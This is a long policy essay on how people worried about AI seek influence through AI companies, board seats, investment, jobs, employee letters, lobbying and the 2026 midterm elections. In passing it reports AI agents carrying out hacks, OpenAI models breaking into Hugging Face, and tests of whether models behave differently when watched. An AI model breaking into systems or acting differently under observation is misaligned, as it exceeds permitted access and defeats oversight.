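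*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that Hassabis also expressed support. But a few days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, and Chinese state media attacked it as a way to hold China back. Without governments, the companies could carry out only the first step and parts of the second.

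### What the companies did next

Anthropic began to carry out the first step within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

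These terms came out of hard bargaining. CNA also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own reviewers. Google, Meta and xAI had already joined them in late September in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so each company can decide how much its auditors see.

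A METR project that Anthropic started before Amodei's essay suggests what such access can achieve. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster.

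The same project tested the last step of the founders' plan, in which a careful company recognizes the dangerous stage when it arrives. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. So even a company that had written its own threshold in advance, and had every reason to watch it, could reach a different judgment from outsiders who saw much of the same data. Anthropic deserves credit for the fact that the public heard about the disagreement.

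On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which outlined legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. For the legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days.

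Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants for everybody. This is consistent with his argument, because a company that waits loses ground unless its rivals wait too. It also shows how little one company thinks it can hold back, even near the front. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a larger sacrifice than it may seem. But if Anthropic develops models twice as fast as before, it still makes nearly 1.8 times its earlier yearly progress even if a delay stops all progress for six weeks. The real reduction would be smaller, because other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

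Anthropic also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month as the second essay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had promised to moderate the pace, not to stop.

OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said OpenAI would start publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they named nobody to verify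 the limits and no penalty for breaking them. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model. He still welcomed the perplexity figures as a step toward a common measure, so each company now influences the other.

### Who gets heard

Amodei's defenders can say that only a leading company could have made this call and been heard. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped. In 2026 Anthropic's main rival matched the first of Amodei's requests within a day. A leading company has money to lose, and it can show that a measure is practical by adopting it first.

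However, a lot had changed between the two appeals besides the person making them. Alberto credits the timing of the essay, which came after a series of hacks by AI agents and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, over the dangers. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have been ready to move anyway. He also immediately granted only the request that didn't require anyone to slow down.

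The other reply is that the founders are asking the world to slow a race they helped create. In *What just happened?* Ngo says Anthropic has a blind spot about its own history. Amodei pushed hard to advance OpenAI's models when he worked there, which did a lot to create the problem he now says he is solving at Anthropic. The strategy was meant to put AI in careful hands, but so far it has mostly increased the number of companies building it. OpenAI began because its founders distrusted Google with DeepMind, Anthropic began because some of OpenAI's staff preferred their own approach, and Musk started xAI after losing his fight for control of OpenAI.

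Someone who helped start a race can be right that it has become dangerous, so Amodei's warning may still be true, but this affects how much credit the strategy deserves. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up AI or how much delay its influence could win, but if its work brought powerful AI forward by a year and its influence later wins a year's delay, the world will have gained roughly no time.

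*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to Amodei's conflict of interest rather than his past. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was about to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position has an interest in rules that fit its own practices and keep its rivals from catching up. Karpf therefore wants someone else to set the pace. Amodei has moved some way toward the same conclusion. In the November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and asked for a law that would bind Anthropic too.

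## Jobs, board seats and shares inside AI companies

Few people who worry about AI will run a company that builds it, but many more could gain some say in one. A director votes on who runs the company. An investor may get a vote too, and founders usually talk to the people who fund them. An employee has no vote, but does the work and sees problems before outsiders do. Any of these is easier than founding a company, but a director, investor or employee can do little unless others in the company cooperate.

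### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought it could not plan ten years ahead, so it wanted a position that let it react to many situations, instead of funding one line of research.

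Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and for serious analysis of future policy problems. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, were already advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships. Close ties like these make it easier to get a board seat, but they probably also make a board member less willing to oppose the people who offered it.

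Some observers thought $30 million was a low price for a board seat, since it was about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a major funder of AI safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that people who took up the subject a year later would see OpenAI among the AI safety grants and assume that the field endorsed it.

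Commenters objected that OpenAI had famous founders and could already hire whomever it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. One added that most of its backers' money had been pledged but not yet given, so $30 million might matter more than it seemed. Hoffman replied that this would be worse, because he believed OpenAI itself increased the danger, as he argued in a companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He thought a large contribution would help OpenAI grow, while a small one would mainly make it more respectable.

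People later argued over both halves of this on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. A commenter who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get going without it, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have looked for investors sooner than 2019. Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The $30 million grant would give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the laboratory could already afford 200 draws, the grant would add only about 3.5 percentage points. The harm therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere, and it seems to have had plenty of options.

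There is also little evidence of benefit. The same commenter said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but did not name any decision that Karnofsky changed. The board had only four members when OpenAI listed them in early 2018, so he held a quarter of the votes. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

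### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

Formally, OpenAI's board had all the power a safety advocate could want. It controlled the company through the nonprofit, and its duty was to the mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. On 17 November 2023, Toner and three of the other five directors, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within five days they had agreed to take him back.

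1. **The directors gave almost no reasons.** Nobody could legally overrule them, but staff and investors had no way to judge whether they were right. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day, and several senior researchers followed.
2. **Investors pressed for Altman's return.** They had no vote, but OpenAI needed more of their money. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal now looked doubtful.
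3. **Microsoft offered the staff somewhere to go.** On 20 November it said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it was ready to take their colleagues too. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so they could carry on with much the same work.
4. **The staff threatened to leave.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it as well, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
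5. **The directors gave way.** Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

If the board had kept to its decision and let the staff leave, Altman and most of the researchers would have been building the same models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. In terms of the break-even condition, the directors had the position (q) but not the means (m), because the staff, money and computing power could all go elsewhere.

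A better-prepared board might have done better. These directors had not won over the staff beforehand or lined up a permanent successor, and they said so little that Altman's supporters could explain the events in their place. The episode also doesn't clearly show how a safety decision would fare, because a law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about the safety of its products. A board that stopped one particular model and published its evidence might find more support among the staff, but it would still have to win them over quickly while a richer company was offering them jobs.

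### Buying shares

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He saw the DeepMind investment partly as a way to stay close to the work and argue for safety. Such access lasts only while the company stays independent, and when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the shareholders sold their stakes and lost any influence that came with them.

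Some shares give their owners no say in how a company is run. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave heavily to AI safety, put $500 million into Anthropic shares without voting rights. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares to repay creditors, and the largest buyer was a fund owned by Abu Dhabi's government.

Tallinn has since defended his AI investments mainly as a way to earn money for safety work. He answers the charge that his money speeds up AI by saying that prominent founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start in most alternative histories. He also donates more when he is richer, and AI shares make him richest if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work needs his money most.

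The weak point in his reply is that the money he replaces may still go to AI. A venture capitalist who loses a place in Anthropic's funding round may invest in another AI company instead, so the industry could end up with more money overall. Tallinn admits a different problem. He can't easily sell shares in a private company, so if AI arrives very soon, he may not be able to turn them into grants in time. Anthropic's stock market listing, which Zvi's *AI #195* noted on the day, should eventually make selling easier, but it came more than five years after Tallinn invested.

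Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on digital money and decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would raise the risk of catastrophe. He also expected owning shares to bias what he thought and said about the company.

Tallinn first read this as a refusal based on functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. He conceded that the criticism of his investments was fair from that point of view. Wei Dai answered that he was relying mostly on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory. Dai suspects that people differ too much for one person's choice to determine many other people's, and that the group who reason alike may be tiny. If Dai is right, Ngo's advice to choose for a much wider group has less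 force for investors, though people can still copy one another.

Tallinn's argument about replacement doesn't address Wei Dai's reasons. A venture capitalist could have supplied the same cash, but not the approval of someone known for worrying about AI. Tallinn accepts that investors like him may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he isn't sure. He hesitated over the question of approval at the time and discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. One critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers considering jobs there could read them. That would be easy and would meet part of Wei Dai's objection, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

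### Taking a job

The most common way into an AI company is to take a job there. Someone inside decides which safety tests a model has to pass and what to do about a borderline result. Anthropic and METR read the same early warning threshold differently, which suggests how much can depend on who makes that judgment. Employees also learn things that outsiders don't. In a June 2024 letter quoted by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of AI companies said they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so.

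The signatories, six of whom stayed anonymous, asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. That would be expected if the agreements worked as the signatories described, but it left readers with little to check. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks.

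Joe Rogero and others advise people worried about AI not to take these jobs. One argument against the jobs, which builds on an idea of Wei Dai's, depends on how easily companies can see a safety problem. A company already wants to fix a problem that is obvious to its managers and customers. An employee who fixes it early may only let the company release its next model sooner, so nobody gains any time. On this view, safety researchers do more good by working on problems that companies can't yet see or don't understand, but companies are less likely to pay for that work.

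The argument is strongest for work that a product needs anyway, such as getting a model to follow instructions. It applies less to someone who tests whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that people are watching, since an awkward result could delay a release. But the company can ignore the result or get rid of the employee. Zvi wrote in *AI #190* (October 2026) that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without giving a good explanation. Long before that happens, working every day with colleagues who believe in the company can change what an employee thinks is reasonable.

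### Daniel Kokotajlo

People who defend taking such jobs often point to Daniel Kokotajlo. He joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it got close to AGI. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign a promise never to criticize it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares, and released most of them from the promise.

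He then helped organize the June 2024 letter and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Kokotajlo would probably have had a smaller audience if he had never worked at OpenAI, and only an employee or former employee could have refused those exit terms.

In a discussion of Ngo's work on the alignment community, a researcher from a small group in Prague argued that someone with even more foresight and integrity would never have joined OpenAI, but that nobody would have noticed. In 2023 his group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning, and had chosen not to pursue them. It got almost no credit for this, and for some years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. If people who never join go unnoticed, famous resignations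 will make joining look better than it is.

Ngo, who worked at OpenAI in the same years as Kokotajlo, thinks nearly all the value of their time there came from learning to deal with people who were working against them. Neither had planned on learning this, and his impression is that most alignment researchers at OpenAI got worse at it. Another commenter was glad that Kokotajlo had worked there, but would tell a typical new safety researcher to avoid the same job, because most people are bad at noticing how incentives change them. Another wrote that far more insiders end up helping the company than leave with its plans.

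His refusal is the best evidence in the case because it changed terms that affected many other people. But most former employees had presumably signed, so his refusal is a poor guide to what the average employee will do.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than a thousand staff at rival AI companies tried to use their influence together by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published on 28 July. They said that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

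The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the attack had alarmed people inside and outside the companies.

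*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the first day's list of signatories, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 people on the list signed anonymously, even though two of the largest employers had given their approval. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), reprints a slightly later count that uses LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount. By that count, 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Zvi also noted that xAI was missing.

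This is the strongest recent evidence that staff can act together across companies, but it isn't clear how much they were pressuring their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Executives had their own reasons to sign, since they were asking the government to solve a problem none of them could solve alone.

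Soares called the statement decent by the standards of 2024, but thought it played down the chance that AI destroys civilization. He disliked the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean either today's hacking or human extinction. Zvi agreed that it was vague, and thought it had to be to get so many signatures. The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted to slow it down, while one of his colleagues signed but opposed stopping. Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic after the statement appeared, partly because he learned that so many people would sign it.

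Since then, governments have mostly agreed to talk. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws published a letter calling on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). There is no evidence that the employees' statement caused either the letter or the agreement, and the summer's hacking incidents are at least as likely an explanation.

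Neither measure gives anyone a way to control the pace of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". When Trump and Xi met in November, they agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, they left this out of their written statements. Trump also said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves made the limited delays and pauses they announced in the autumn.

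OpenAI's staff got much more in 2023, when about nine in ten of them threatened to leave and the board gave in within two days. The 2026 signatories were a far smaller share of their companies' staff, and they threatened nothing. Threatening to resign would also have been riskier for them. In 2023 Microsoft offered jobs to people who wanted to go on building AI under Altman, but researchers who resigned to slow AI down could not expect a rival AI company to hire them to do that.

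## Influence over governments and elections, and the opposition it meets

Other people worried about AI had been trying to influence governments for years before the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* turned to the American government. They paid for staff in government offices, advised officials, helped to write laws and, in 2026, spent heavily on elections. All of these methods except passing a law depend on lasting power. An adviser is useful only while somebody listens to her, and money spent on a candidate helps safety only if he wins, still agrees with his backers a year later and can find enough votes to pass a law.

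### Staff and advisers

Few members of Congress employ anyone who knows much about AI. In 2022 a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, began recruiting people who do, paying their salaries and placing them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave it nearly $3 million in startup funding. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, some of them in offices that were working on AI rules. Busy officials find a free expert hard to refuse, so a few million dollars can have considerable influence. But the fellows work for the officials, who can ignore their advice, and most placements last only a year or two.

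Outside experts sometimes had more effect. RAND, a research institute that has long advised the American military, helped the White House with its October 2023 executive order on AI, which made companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. According to Politico, RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded the same autumn, survived a change of government, though ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Closing an institute is harder than revoking an executive order, because the government has to dismiss the staff and lose their expertise.

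### Laws in California and New York

Advocates got their most durable results from state legislatures. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a bill that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and two other groups co-sponsored. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and follow them. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, whose main author was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman.

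Much of the AI industry wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next month, AI investors and executives launched a political fund.

### The 2026 midterms

That fund, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* names Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. The fund followed a model that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge,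 2026) describes the model as one in which an industry builds up a huge reserve, punishes candidates who want to regulate it and rewards friendly ones in both parties.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up a network called Public First to rival a pro-AI super PAC and support candidates who want to regulate AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports on both groups and on a third, from Meta, that aimed partly to counter state regulation.

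In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's policy arm. Anthropic said vast resources had gone to groups opposing safeguards and few organized efforts existed on the other side. At the time it wanted transparency rules, export controls on chips and targeted regulation of biological weapons and cyberattacks. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it also wanted governments to be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

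Anthropic barred the group from using either gift to influence an election. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a network with $40 million for policy campaigns can save its other donors' money for candidates. Some of that money also came from people at Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC and several employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

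The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had been the favorite from the start, so Bores might have lost even without the industry's spending.

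The contest made both sides wary of spending on the general election. Sledge analyzed federal records a week before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline".

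| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework in place of state rules | Stricter oversight, with state laws kept unless Congress passes something stronger |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Best-known win | Defeat of Bores | Election of Scott Wiener |
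| Best-known loss | Graham in South Carolina | Bores in New York |

The totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit. Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because it backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost, which is hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless Stan's count leaves out the safe seats. Public First took more risks and did better with Democrats than with Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

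Public First's best result was probably that people who had already written AI laws won seats in Congress. Wiener won Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco against the candidate she had endorsed (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat. Public First had put $3 million into a committee supporting Wiener, but he was a well-known legislator who had represented the city for years, and nobody can say how he would have done without the money.

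Public anger about AI probably mattered more than either network. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress partly by campaigning against data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favoring faster AI adoption. We can't tell from that figure whether supporting AI made any of them lose, because Republicans were losing across the country and we don't know how many House Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

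Neither network can be sure how its candidates will vote once elected. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. A new law also has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and survive a possible veto, while its opponents need only 41 senators or a president willing to veto it. Leading the Future could therefore get much of what it paid for even if it has lost the argument with the public.

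### Leicht's warning about the next wave of money

Far more money may be coming. In *The Flood*, written after the Bores race, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht pointed out that many employees of AI companies care deeply about safety and would soon become rich as their companies went public. Anthropic went public in November. Leicht thinks the employees' money could help American politics, but he expects most of it to go through a handful of organizations that use the same tactics.

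Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and given the government's AI testing center more money. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption of state laws to murders and school shootings. Leicht worries that any politician who wants to try a new compromise on safety will remember those advertisements.

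Leicht offers two reasons for the group's behavior. The group expects better terms later, as the public becomes more worried. It also belongs to an alliance with labor unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. Leicht finds both reasons defensible, and admits he liked the bill. The midterms have made the first reason look stronger since he wrote, because a Democratic Congress could offer safety advocates more, but they still need 60 senators, including some Republicans.

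Concentrated funding also makes AI safety easier to attack, because opponents can raise money against a few organizations with the same donors. Leicht notes that opponents don't have to match the donors' spending to cancel it out, and the Bores race fits this. He adds that such fights scare politicians away from the subject altogether. He recommends funding many groups that disagree with one another, including hawks, free-market advocates and people who want AI development to stop, and accepting that donors won't control their tactics.

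The weak point of Leicht's plan is that reporters can follow money through many organizations as easily as through a few. Politico's articles connected Horizon and RAND, which do quite different work, through their common funder. So the plan would need groups that really disagree, not just more groups. Defenders of concentration answer that Democrats will write the law and can't win without labor and child-safety groups, so donors should back the alliance that exists. Leicht replies that money buys less in a fierce contest than earlier, when politicians are still deciding what to think.

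### Resistance to power, whatever the motive

Ngo had predicted this kind of reaction in 2024 in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, where he claimed that the world has strong defenses against attempts to gain power, whatever the stated motive. People have learned that those who want power usually have a good argument for it. So they often ask who would gain power instead of judging the argument, and resist if they dislike the answer. Ngo thought advocates could easily overrate the importance of bad publicity, and that avoiding it sometimes does more harm than the publicity itself. But he also thought that damage to reputation accumulates and makes disputes over facts tribal.

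The usual accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that critics think the company wants rules that hinder its competitors, and that Amodei insists his concern is genuine. Anthropic answers that the rules it supports would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, including itself. This addresses the worry about small companies, but not Karpf's objection that a leading company gains from rules that fit its own practices. Critics and defenders could both be right, since the same rule can reduce danger and help the company that supports it.

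Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, opposed Wiener's 2024 bill because they feared it would make developers answer for what strangers did with a model after its release, and so discourage them from releasing it. Around the same time, a loose online movement called effective accelerationism argued for building AI as fast as possible. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, listed "existential risk" among the ideas its readers should oppose, and two years later he was helping to fund Leading the Future.

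It is hard to tell how much of this opposition is a defense against power. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and would dislike costly rules even from advocates with no other influence. Better evidence comes from people who had no money at stake or who acted against their employer's interest, and in some of the clearest examples, the opposition hurt the industry. After Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers attributed to the backlash, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). People resisted accelerationist money much as they had resisted safety money, as one would expect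 from Ngo's claim.

Ngo also claimed that the outcomes of power-seeking strategies would vary more and more widely. He argued that few people had fought over AI because few believed that controlling it was an important kind of power. Once more people believed this, those who are extremely good at winning such fights would join in, and plans that depend on beating them would become harder to carry out. He also warned of a loop in which someone who feels responsible for making sure everything goes well tries to control other people, they resist, and their resistance convinces him that he needs more control.

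The growth in spending supports the first part. One of Ngo's readers estimated AI safety lobbying at about $2 million in 2023, and the two networks spent more than $115 million on the midterms. The comparison is rough because lobbying and election spending are different, but the scale has clearly grown. Bigger spenders are already involved in the same elections, including Elon Musk, who alone put in more than $445 million.

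Whether winning has become harder is less clear. The safety side faced richer opponents than ever but had its best year in national politics, because the public had become worried too. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, expected allies as well as rivals. He said that more and more people would become AI safety people as AI grew more powerful, and that perhaps half of them would be making things worse without anyone knowing which half. A commenter on the piece objected to treating the rest of humanity as teammates. He thought that survival might require restricting open models or centralizing development, and that advocates should be ready to win power struggles if it did. But being ready to fight does not guarantee winning. Public First lost in Manhattan despite outspending its opponents almost two to one.

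### Whether AI would have split the parties anyway

Another commenter thought Ngo's advice had proved nearly irrelevant. On this view, American voters are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that any prominent issue will divide them, however modestly its advocates behave. Only a different electoral system, such as proportional representation, would prevent this. Advocates therefore face a trade-off, because Congress rarely passes a law on a subject nobody cares about, but widespread interest makes the subject partisan.

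If Ngo is right, opposition should follow attempts to gain power, whereas if the commenter is right, it should follow public attention. The evidence so far partly supports both. In November 2025 the Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later, after the most expensive AI campaign yet, Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed widely only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

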